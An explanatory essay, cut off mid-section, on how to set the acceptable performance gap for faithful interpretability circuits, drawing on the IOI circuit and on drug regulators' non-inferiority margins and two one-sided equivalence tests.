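# How large a performance gap a faithful interpretability explanation may have

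## What a faithfulness score is and where the margin comes in

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces a network's algorithm as a very large set of numbers, and researchers try to work backwards from the numbers to the algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. One common test is to run a simplified version of the network in place of the original, called the full model, and compare how well the two perform. They rarely match exactly, so someone has to decide how much worse the simplified version may do and still count as an explanation of the full model.

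### Circuits and decompositions

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for coming next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the components that compute the logits are mainly attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards.

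A circuit is a subset of this graph which, according to the researchers who propose it, produces the model's behaviour on one task. The other main kind of simplification is a decomposition, which rewrites the model's activations (the numbers its components pass on) or its weights (the numbers fixed in training) as a sum of simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

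$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Here the $v_i$ are directions learned from data, the $f_i$ measure how strongly each direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. On any one input most of the $f_i$ are zero, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a plural subject. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the part of the activation that the other terms don't capture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the decomposed activations, and removing it makes the model perform worse.

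Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to weights. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into many very simple matrices that add up to the originals, and trained the split so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

### Ablation

To test a circuit, researchers have to ablate the components outside it, which means replacing each one's output with an uninformative value. They cannot just delete these components, because the ones they keep still need some input in place of the missing outputs.

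The simplest choice is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant, so zero ablation can break a model by removing something that has little to do with the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input, often a similar sentence with a different right answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled. Both keep activations closer to their usual range and delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every input calls for a name, they remove the information about which name comes next but keep the information that the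 next word is a name.

Every kind of ablation disturbs the circuit itself. Its components still compute in the normal way, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that they do so on altered inputs.

Researchers measure faithfulness because a circuit diagram can look convincing and be wrong. Anyone who studies a circuit instead of the full model assumes that the omitted parts do not matter for the task, and ablating those parts tests that assumption. Hanna and colleagues say that faithfulness is what justifies studying circuits at all, since conclusions from an unfaithful circuit may not hold for the model.

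### The indirect object identification circuit

In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a book to", and should continue with "Mary". Researchers still use IOI as a standard test case, as Geng and colleagues did in October 2026.

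Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the full model averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

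The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Its core finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other, a procedure that a person could carry out.

- *Duplicate token heads* register that "John" has appeared before.
- *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for the subject of the sentence) pass this on, and so steer the next class away from "John".
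- *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.
- *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* together form a second route for detecting the repetition.
- *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are ablated.
- *Negative name mover heads* push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

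To test the circuit, they mean-ablated the attention heads outside it, taking the averages from the same templates filled with three unrelated names. They left the MLPs intact, so the claim concerns only attention heads. The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Since 0.46 is 13% of 3.56, they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

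### The score

That 87% is the circuit's result divided by the model's. Much later work first subtracts the ablated baseline, which is the result left when everything the explanation could name has been ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{ablated baseline})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{ablated baseline})}$$

Here $m$ is the researchers' chosen measure of performance, often the logit difference. Marks and colleagues used this form with mean ablation, and so did Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose it for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because a score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the baseline and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's logit difference. They also note that the metrics for circuits are "largely not standardized",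 so two published percentages may not be comparable.

Suppose, for illustration, that ablating everything in the IOI case left a logit difference of 0.50. The score would be (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85. With a baseline of zero it would be 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87, as in the original calculation. The true baseline for IOI is probably near zero, because Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, and the model then gives "John" and "Mary" roughly equal probability.

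On other tasks the subtraction matters a great deal. Hanna and colleagues also study gender bias, with sentences such as "The nurse said that". There the corrupted input makes the model output the opposite pronoun, so the baseline is negative. If the full model scores 2, the circuit 1 and the baseline −2 (again invented numbers), plain division gives 50%, while the formula gives 3 / 4, or 75%. A lower baseline therefore makes the same shortfall look smaller.

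*Loss recovered*, a standard score for sparse autoencoders described in *SAEBench* (2025), applies the same formula to decompositions. It uses the language model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To compute the score, researchers replace the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For the baseline, they set that activation to zero.

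People quote these scores as percentages, but they can fall below 0 or rise above 1 (100%). A circuit scores below 0 if it does worse than the baseline, for instance because the parts that remain push towards the wrong answer. It scores above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens easily, because the full model contains components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, and ablating them raises the logit difference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives this explanation for its own scores above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores as far apart as 3.48 and 0.07 for two circuits. When Miller and colleagues re-measured the IOI circuit with other kinds of ablation, they got values above 100% and below 0%.

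A score above 1 is also a gap. A score of 1.13 looks good if the aim is to find parts of the model that do the task well, but if the aim is to describe what the full model does, it is as far off as 0.87. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers often conflate the two aims by calling both "faithfulness", and they gave each aim its own metric. Wang and colleagues took the absolute value of the difference, so their criterion penalises deviations in either direction.

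### The missing margin

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes the gap as "only 13%", but nothing in the experiment shows that 13% is small. The paper requires the circuit to perform similarly to the full model but doesn't specify how close the two must be. In a post on the forum LessWrong analysing the paper's criteria, the researchers Niels and Iván restate this requirement as a gap that is small "for some definition of small".

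Intuition does not settle the matter either, because the size of the gap depends on how one expresses it. In logits the circuit loses 13%. In odds, it makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one where the full model makes it 35 times as probable, a loss of more than a third. If the choice is between the two names alone, the probability of the right one drops from about 97% to about 96%, which hardly anyone would call a failure. (These conversions treat the average logit difference as if it belonged to a single typical sentence.)

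Wang and colleagues chose their circuit over one with a smaller gap. The alternative, a smaller "naïve" circuit without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so any margin between 0.1 and 0.46 would have accepted it and rejected theirs. They preferred the larger circuit because it stayed closer to the full model when they ablated further heads in both, a property they call completeness. The naïve circuit lacks the backup heads that the full model can still use after such ablations.

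Researchers tolerate a gap to keep explanations small. They could always close it by adding components, since the full model scores exactly 1 as an explanation of itself, but an explanation as large as the model explains nothing. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports small circuits with a score of 1 for IOI and two other simple tasks. More often, closing the last few points of the gap takes many more components. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two versions of a model on IOI, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to cause errors. The standard version needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained version needed 1,000 and 2,000.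 At 70%, however, the standard version had the smaller subgraph. The margin therefore affects how complicated an explanation is, and even which of two networks looks simpler.

The tolerated gap varies widely. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance. Marks and colleagues presented a case study of a circuit that scores 0.21, which they had limited to 86 nodes so that people could label them all. Some authors make the tolerance explicit. For example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as ε-faithful if its accuracy falls short of the full model's by at most ε. This definition leaves the value of ε open. That value is the margin, the largest gap that one will still treat as unimportant. The question is how large the margin may be and what could justify it.

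Interpretability researchers have proposed five ways to handle the performance gap between an explanation and the model. Some require the explanation to keep a set share of the model's effect. Others require a statistical test of whether the explanation and the model perform the same. Others convert the gap into lost capability. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an autoencoder scoring 98.2% on the usual measure left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some base the acceptable gap on the explanation's intended use, and some would set no threshold and report performance at every explanation size.

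Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. When an effective treatment already exists, a trial may compare a new drug with that treatment instead of a placebo, and test whether the new drug is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The full model corresponds to the established treatment, the circuit to the new drug and the ablated baseline to the placebo. These trials compare the margin with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If the interval for the IOI gap ran from 10% to 16% (invented figures), the circuit would pass with a margin of 20% but fail with one of 15%, even though the measured gap of 13% is smaller than both.

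## The view that a set share of the model's effect must be kept

The most common way to set the margin is to count a circuit as faithful if it keeps at least a set percentage of the full model's effect. A threshold of 80%, for example, allows a loss of 20%. Thresholds in recent work range from 70% to 95%, usually without an argument for the particular number. Drug regulators also require a share of an effect to be preserved, and they have worked out which effect the share is taken from and how to allow for measurement uncertainty.

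### Pass marks in circuit research

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, an entry in an online checklist for claims about mechanisms, sets the threshold at 70%. A researcher can meet it by ablating everything outside the circuit and showing that the circuit still performs at 70% of the full model's level. They can also run the model on a corrupted input, restore the circuit's activations from the original input, and show that this recovers 70% of the difference between the model's scores on the two inputs. The entry calls this threshold standard but gives no reason for it.

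The restoration test subtracts a baseline and the ablation test doesn't, so a score of 70% means something different in each. The circuit in the invented gender-bias example scored 50% by plain division and 75% with the baseline subtracted, so it would fail the ablation test and pass the restoration test.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, require a circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They studied how two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, handle gender that is part of a word's meaning ("The sister is nice, isn't she") and gender that is only a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't she"), and looked for the smallest such circuit for each type of sentence. They took this framework from Hanna and colleagues, who used 85%, and they don't explain the lower figure where they introduce it.

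The choice of pass mark affects how one reads their results, because they also ran each circuit on the other tasks. In Llama, circuits for predicting a gender word such as "female" averaged 77.2% on tasks of the same kind and 72.9% on pronoun tasks. Both averages would pass at 70%, and one could then say that these circuits explain each other's tasks, but both would fail at 80%.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set the threshold at 95%, but they measure it in probabilities and subtract no baseline. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only eight neurons in each MLP be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They set the neurons outside the circuit to zero and added neurons to the circuit until it gave "eat" 95% of that probability, or about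 0.93. This took 11 neurons. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% threshold.

Whether a 95% threshold is stricter than a 70% threshold depends on the scale used for each. The circuit's probability of 0.93 is about 95% of the full model's 0.98. These probabilities correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 for the circuit and 49 to 1 for the full model, and the logarithms of those odds are 2.6 and 3.9. The circuit therefore keeps only about two-thirds of the full model's log odds, measured from even odds, and would miss a 70% threshold on that scale.

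When researchers look for the smallest circuit that passes, they stop searching as soon as the circuit reaches the pass mark, so that mark largely determines the size of the gap. The margin in a drug trial doesn't affect the gap this way, because a company can't keep removing parts of a drug until it is only just good enough.

The threshold can also be absolute. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most of the weights are zero, and looked for circuits that reached a fixed loss on a task instead of a share of the full model's score. This kind of target measures whether a circuit does the task well. It is a weaker test of faithfulness, because a circuit can meet the target and still perform much worse than the full model. If the full model itself misses the target, a circuit that matches it exactly will also fail.

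### M1 and M2

Regulators need margins for trials that can't include a placebo group because withholding an effective treatment from seriously ill patients would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers what such a trial can prove.

Let $C$ be the average outcome on the established treatment and $T$ the average outcome on the new drug. The shortfall is $C - T$, and the trial succeeds if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is below the margin $M$.

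FDA defines two values for the margin. M1 is the entire effect that the established treatment can be relied on to have. If the new drug falls short of the established treatment by less than M1, it has kept some of the effect and so does better than a placebo would have. M2 is the largest shortfall that is still clinically acceptable. It cannot exceed M1 and is usually a fraction of it. If M2 is 40% of M1, a drug that passes has preserved at least 60% of the effect.

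The new trial has no placebo group, so it cannot measure M1. Researchers instead estimate M1 from earlier placebo-controlled trials. FDA warns them not to assume that the largest effect seen in any of those trials, or even the average, will occur again. They normally set M1 at the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval around the effect estimated from those trials.

FDA enforces M1 much more rigidly than M2. A trial that fails to exclude a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the drug works at all, so FDA would rarely accept it. If a trial aimed to exclude a loss of 50% of M1 but could exclude only a loss of 52%, FDA might accept the result, because the drug clearly has an effect and the 50% limit was a matter of judgment.

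For heart drugs, 50% has become the usual figure. FDA considers it important to retain at least half of the effect, but it also acknowledges that preserving 60% or more would often require impractically many patients. Drug companies wanted a better-defined M2. EFSPI, a federation of industry statisticians, called the choice of fraction "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft.

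### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives a simple numerical example. Consultation on the guideline ended on 31 May 2026, and EMA still listed it as a draft that August. On its website, EMA already describes the guidance this draft replaces, *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority*, as superseded.

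In the example, earlier trials found that the established treatment beats placebo by 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The cautious end of the interval is 10, so M1 is 10. Suppose the regulator wants the new drug to preserve 60% of the effect. The margin is then

$$M = (1 - q) \times L = (1 - 0.6) \times 10 = 4$$

where $q$ is the share to preserve and $L$ is the lower limit from the earlier trials. The 60% is a minimum. If the true effect is 13, a loss of 4 leaves 69% of it, and if the true effect is 16 it leaves 75%.

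The new trial then finds that the new drug does better than the established one by 5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11. At worst, it falls short by 1 point, which is less than the margin of 4, so the drug passes. Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method, or the 95%-95% method, because it uses one 95% interval to set the margin and another to test the new drug against it.

The synthesis method does everything in one step. It never sets a margin in points. Instead it combines the old and new results into a single quantity:

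$$(T - C_{\text{new}}) + (1 - q)(C_{\text{old}} - P)$$

Here $P$ is the average outcome on placebo. The left-hand term is the new drug's advantage over the established one, which is negative if the new drug is worse. The right-hand term is how much of the established drug's effect the regulator is willing to lose. If the sum is above zero, the actual loss is smaller than the permitted loss. In EMA's example the sum is 5 + 0.4 × 13, or 10.2, with a confidence interval from 4.1 to 16.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the drug passes by this method too.

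The methods differ in how they combine uncertainty. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is 1.53 for the old effect and 3.06 for the new comparison. The synthesis method estimates the new drug's benefit over placebo and combines the two errors with the usual formula for independent errors, $\sqrt{1.53^2 + 3.06^2} = 3.42$. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them to get 4.59, as if both estimates were certain to err in the unfavourable direction, so it is harder to pass.

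FDA generally wants this extra caution for M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2. EMA sees a drawback in the synthesis method because it produces no margin in the units of the outcome, so nobody can judge whether the loss it allows would matter to patients.

### The warfarin example

The FDA applies both methods to the SPORTIF V trial, which compared ximelagatran, then a new anticoagulant, with warfarin, the established one. The patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The margin came from six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin published between 1989 and 1993.

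1. Pooled together, the six trials gave a risk ratio of 0.361, which means that patients on warfarin had about 36% as many strokes and similar events as patients on placebo. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.248 to 0.527.
2. The cautious end is 0.527. Seen from the other side, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1 / 0.527, or 1.898. This is M1.
3. FDA wanted ximelagatran to preserve half of the effect. Risk ratios multiply, so half of the effect corresponds to the square root of 1.898, which is 1.378. This is M2.
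4. In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12.

The upper limit, 2.12, is above both margins, so the trial does not show that ximelagatran preserves half of warfarin's effect, or even that it is better than a placebo.

The synthesis method gives the same result. On the logarithmic scale, ximelagatran's disadvantage is 0.329, and the permitted loss is 0.51, half of warfarin's effect of 1.02. The disadvantage minus the permitted loss is about −0.18. Dividing this by the standard error of 0.23 gives a test statistic of −0.789, but passing requires −1.96 or lower. The fixed-margin version gives −0.618, slightly further from passing.

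Interpretability researchers usually score circuits with a ratio of averages. Ximelagatran would have passed on that measure, because a loss of 0.329 out of 1.02 means that it kept about 68% of warfarin's effect, more than the required 50%.

FDA's guidance also gives a cancer example with an even larger contrast. Two trials compared Xeloda, an oral drug for colorectal cancer, with the standard treatment of the time. In one trial, survival was practically identical in the two groups, so a ratio of averages would give a score of 100%. But after including the uncertainty, the analysts could conclude only that Xeloda had lost no more than 90% of the standard treatment's advantage over an older one. In the other trial, Xeloda did slightly better, and the limit was 39%.

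### The constancy assumption

Both methods combine results from different trials. They work only if the established treatment is as effective in the new trial as it was in the old ones, which regulators call the constancy assumption. If M1 is 10 but the established treatment's true effect in the new trial is only 3, a drug that falls short of that treatment by 4 points passes M1 even though it is worse than a placebo. The new trial must also be able to reveal a difference, which is called assay sensitivity.

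FDA checked the warfarin trials for problems. One of the six admitted only patients who had recently had a stroke or a transient blockage of blood flow to the brain. On placebo, 13.3% of them had another event each year, compared with 3–8% in the other trials. Warfarin still reduced the risk by a similar proportion (a risk ratio of 0.31), which FDA found relatively reassuring. The absolute effects differed widely, however, with warfarin preventing about 9 events per 100 patients per year in that trial and between 2 and 5 in the others.

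An effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another. The FDA learned this from drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. To evaluate one such drug, reteplase, it started from old trials of streptokinase, which reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. Preserving half of that lower limit gave a margin of 1.05 points, and reteplase passed. But as general care improved over the years, fewer patients in the placebo groups died. With fewer deaths to prevent, the same proportional benefit would save fewer lives, and a margin fixed in percentage points would become too generous. For later drugs of this type, the FDA used ratios of death rates.

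Sometimes the old trials can't justify any margin. Six large trials had tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In the largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo, and the pooled interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. FDA concludes that aspirin can't serve as the established treatment in a trial that needs such a margin. The same problem arises for a circuit when the full model barely beats the ablated baseline on a task. The percentage of the effect that the circuit keeps then means very little, because it is calculated by dividing by a very small difference.

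### The same calculation for a circuit

Suppose a researcher applies the fixed-margin method to a circuit, using invented numbers. The researcher measures how far the full model's logit difference exceeds the ablated baseline and finds an average of 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.6. M1, the cautious value, is the lower limit, 3.0. If the circuit has to keep 80% of the effect, it may lose 20% of 3.0, so M2 is 0.6. The researcher then runs the full model and the circuit on a separate set of sentences and calculates the circuit's average shortfall with its confidence interval. The circuit passes if the upper limit of that interval is below 0.6.

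| Case | Average shortfall | 95% interval | Share kept, from averages alone | Result with a margin of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.62 | 85% | fails |
| Circuit A, four times as many sentences | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 85% | passes |
| Circuit B | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.65 | 81% | fails |

All three would pass an 80% mark on averages alone. Circuit A fails at first only because the researcher tested too few sentences to rule out a loss of 0.6. It would have passed even then under the synthesis method, which permits a loss of 20% of 3.3, or 0.66. This exceeds the measured loss by 0.18, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.33.

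Circuit B would fail even with more data, because its average shortfall is already larger than the margin. It resembles a circuit pruned until it only just passes an 80% mark. To get a circuit within the margin, researchers would have to stop pruning earlier and accept a larger one.

Published circuit scores are typically a ratio of two averages, like the 87% for the IOI circuit. The lack of a confidence interval for that score may seem harmless, because Wang and colleagues averaged over 100,000 sentences and the sampling error must be tiny. Adding more sentences is also easy, so interpretability researchers can't argue, as heart researchers can, that a stricter share would require too many subjects.

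But those 100,000 sentences came from only 15 templates. If the claim is about the task in general, the templates are comparable to FDA's separate trials, and the relevant variation is the difference in shortfall between templates. When the results of old trials differ by more than chance would explain, FDA asks for a meta-analysis that accounts for this variation, which makes the margin smaller. Treating the templates the same way would widen the interval around the 87%, perhaps by a lot.

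The constancy assumption has a counterpart here. It holds trivially when a researcher measures the model's effect and the circuit's shortfall on the same kinds of sentences with the same kind of ablation, but it can fail when someone reuses the margin elsewhere. Suppose the full model exceeds the baseline by only 0.5 on a new type of sentence. An empty circuit would then fall short by 0.5 and pass a margin of 0.6. The choice of ablation also matters because it changes both the baseline and the circuit's score.

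### When the effect is large

EMA itself raises the most serious objection to preserved shares. Its draft recommends preserving a share of the established treatment's effect when a trial aims to show that the new drug works at all. But when the aim is to show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse than the established one, EMA rejects a margin based on a share alone, because someone also has to consider what the loss would mean for patients. If the established treatment has a very large effect, losing a modest share of it can still be serious.

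In one illustration from FDA's advice on antibiotics, 10–20% of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 70–80% recover with an established drug. The drug's effect is therefore at least 50 percentage points. A rule of preserving half that effect would let a new antibiotic cure 25 fewer patients in every 100 than the established drug, but the margins commonly chosen for antibiotics are 10 to 15 points.

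The full model in the IOI experiment ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. If the ablated baseline is at chance, 50%, the model's effect is 49.3 points. A pass mark of 80% would then allow a circuit to lose 9.9 points and be right in only 89.4% of sentences. The circuit would make errors in 10.6% of sentences, about 15 times as often as the model. Because the model is nearly perfect on this task, almost all of the circuit's errors would be ones the model doesn't make.

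Requiring an explanation to keep a set share of the model's effect rules out explanations that are no better than nothing, but this is a weaker reason to require a share for circuits than for drugs. Drug regulators use shares to show indirectly that a new drug beats a placebo when the trial has no placebo group. A drug that preserves 60% of an established treatment's reliable effect must be better than a placebo, and it probably still is if the established treatment has become somewhat less effective since the old trials. The EMA considers a trial that compares the new drug, the established drug and a placebo scientifically ideal, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical. Interpretability researchers can always run the ablated baseline alongside the circuit and the full model, so they can check directly whether the circuit beats it.

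Requiring a set share can still protect a conclusion that researchers carry over to untested inputs, where the model's effect may be smaller. If M1 is 3.0 and the required share is 80%, a circuit that passes falls short of the model by less than 0.6. As long as the shortfall doesn't grow on the new inputs, the circuit stays better than the baseline until the model's effect drops below 0.6, a fifth of its original size. A share of 50% would protect the conclusion until the effect had halved. To choose between 50% and 80% on these grounds, a researcher would need to know how much the model's effect varies across the inputs in question.

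## The view that sameness must be shown by a statistical test

Researchers who require an explanation to reproduce a set share of the effect accept some loss as normal but limit its size. Other researchers think a correct explanation should perform the same as the full model, apart from differences too small to matter, and they want a statistical test to show it. Drug regulators use a test of this kind to approve generic drugs. An ordinary significance test isn't enough, because failing to find a difference between a circuit and the model doesn't show that they perform the same.

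### Why failing to find a difference is not enough

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher tries to rule out. In the ordinary test, this assumption is that the circuit and the full model have the same average score. If the results would be very unlikely under it, the researcher concludes that the two differ. Otherwise, the researcher can conclude very little, because there may be no difference or there may have been too few prompts to reveal one. If this outcome counted as a pass, almost any circuit could pass when tested on only a handful of prompts.

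Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied a comparison of the same form. Developers compress a language model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, and announce that the smaller version performs as well as the original. Singh examined 16 such announcements. None had stated in advance how large a difference would count as a loss. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards.

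Singh also reanalysed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, using a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy. Among newer releases from a single vendor, 17% of the comparisons were precise enough to show equivalence and 6% showed a detectable difference. In 78% the data could establish neither. Older releases by hobbyists and other community members did worse, with 5% equivalent, 27% different and 69% unresolved. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a few comparisons showed a detectable difference that was also smaller than the margin.)

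### Two one-sided tests

The remedy is to make a large difference the null hypothesis, so that the researcher has to rule it out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests (TOST). Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, set it out in a 1987 paper, and the psychologist Daniël Lakens wrote a widely used introduction to it in 2017.

Let $\mu$ be the true average shortfall, the full model's score minus the circuit's, and let $\Delta$ be the margin. The two null hypotheses are

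$$H_{01}: \mu \le -\Delta \qquad\qquad H_{02}: \mu \ge +\Delta$$

The test has two null hypotheses, that the circuit does better than the model by at least the margin $\Delta$ and that it does worse by at least $\Delta$. A researcher who can reject both, each at the 5% level, concludes that the true difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. With too few prompts, the researcher can reject neither, and the circuit fails the test. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, the test "shifts the burden of proof".

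The researcher can carry out the same procedure more simply by calculating the 90% confidence interval for the shortfall and checking whether all of it lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error, so the interval leaves out 5% at each end. Running two tests doesn't raise the overall error rate above 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once. The non-inferiority trials described earlier use the 95% interval, which is stricter.

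Suppose a circuit's logit difference is on average 0.20 lower than the full model's, the shortfall has a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts, and the margin is 0.36. These three numbers are invented, but the margin is about a tenth of GPT-2 small's score of 3.56 on IOI. With these numbers, the test result depends on how many prompts the researcher used.

| | 200 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
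| Average shortfall | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.27 to 0.67 |
| Ordinary test | difference detected | no difference detected |
| 90% interval | 0.08 to 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| TOST with a margin of 0.36 | equivalent | equivalence not shown |

With 200 prompts, the circuit is detectably worse than the model but still equivalent to it, because the shortfall is smaller than the margin. With 20 prompts, the ordinary test detects no shortfall, although the true one could be as large as 0.59. A researcher who relied on the ordinary test would therefore accept the circuit with 20 prompts and reject it with 200, even though 200 prompts give better evidence.

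The number of prompts needed depends on how close the true shortfall is to the margin. With a margin of 0.36, a circuit whose true shortfall is 0.20 needs about 240 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. A circuit with a shortfall of 0.30 needs about 1,700 for the same chance. The IOI circuit would fail however many prompts the researchers used, because its shortfall of 0.46 is larger than the margin.

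These calculations assume that the circuit and the model run on the same prompts, so that the researcher can take the difference between their scores on each one. This removes the variation that arises because some prompts are harder than others for both. In Singh's data, taking differences cut the number of test questions needed to about a quarter. According to Singh, a test typically needs 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points, and four times as many for a margin of 1 point.

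Singh aims for an 80% chance of passing when the two models are equally accurate, which takes about 2,570 questions. The formula gives 1,855 because it accounts for chance making the measured difference too large in only one direction. Chance can do so in either direction, so 1,855 questions give about a 60% chance of passing.

### The rule for generic drugs

TOST is most familiar from the approval of generic drugs. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name product, so regulators don't usually ask its manufacturer to repeat the trials that showed the drug works. Volunteers typically take both products at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, both in total and at its peak. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the brand's. The generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies entirely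 between 80% and 125%.

The range is symmetrical as a ratio, though its limits are not equally far from 100%. If the generic delivers 80% as much as the brand, the brand delivers 125% as much as the generic (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), so the verdict doesn't depend on which product is divided by the other. On a natural logarithmic scale, the limits are −0.223 and +0.223.

The whole interval must fall within the limits, so in practice a generic's measured ratio has to be well above 80%. People sometimes misread the rule as allowing a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug. A generic with a measured ratio of 93% passes if its interval runs from 88% to 98%, but fails if the interval runs from 79% to 109%.

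The 20% limit came from the medical judgement of FDA's experts, who considered a larger difference in the amount of drug reaching the blood undesirable. They did not derive it from placebo trials, which regulators use to derive M1 and M2. The limit also depends on the consequences of error. EMA has used a narrower range, about 90% to 111%, for drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

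Before TOST, companies often used a method called the power approach. They ran an ordinary test for a difference and counted a non-significant result as a pass, provided the study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. This guards against very small studies, but it also makes the test harder to pass as a study becomes more precise. With a standard error of 7 percentage points, the power approach accepts measured differences of up to about 14 points, and TOST accepts up to about 8.5. If a larger study reduces the standard error to 1 point, the power approach accepts only differences below 2 points, because anything larger is now detectable. TOST accepts measured differences of up to about 18 points, because the study is now precise enough to show that the true difference is below 20.

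An interpretability researcher could borrow the rule and accept any circuit whose faithfulness score is reliably between 0.80 and 1.25. The IOI circuit's 87% would probably pass if sampling error were the only uncertainty. But the 20% margin was a judgement about drug levels in patients' blood, so it is no reason to think that a 20% loss of logit difference is unimportant.

### The first equivalence test for circuits

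Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, appear to have been the first to apply a formal equivalence test to circuits. They tested six that other researchers use as benchmarks. Four came from trained models:

- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
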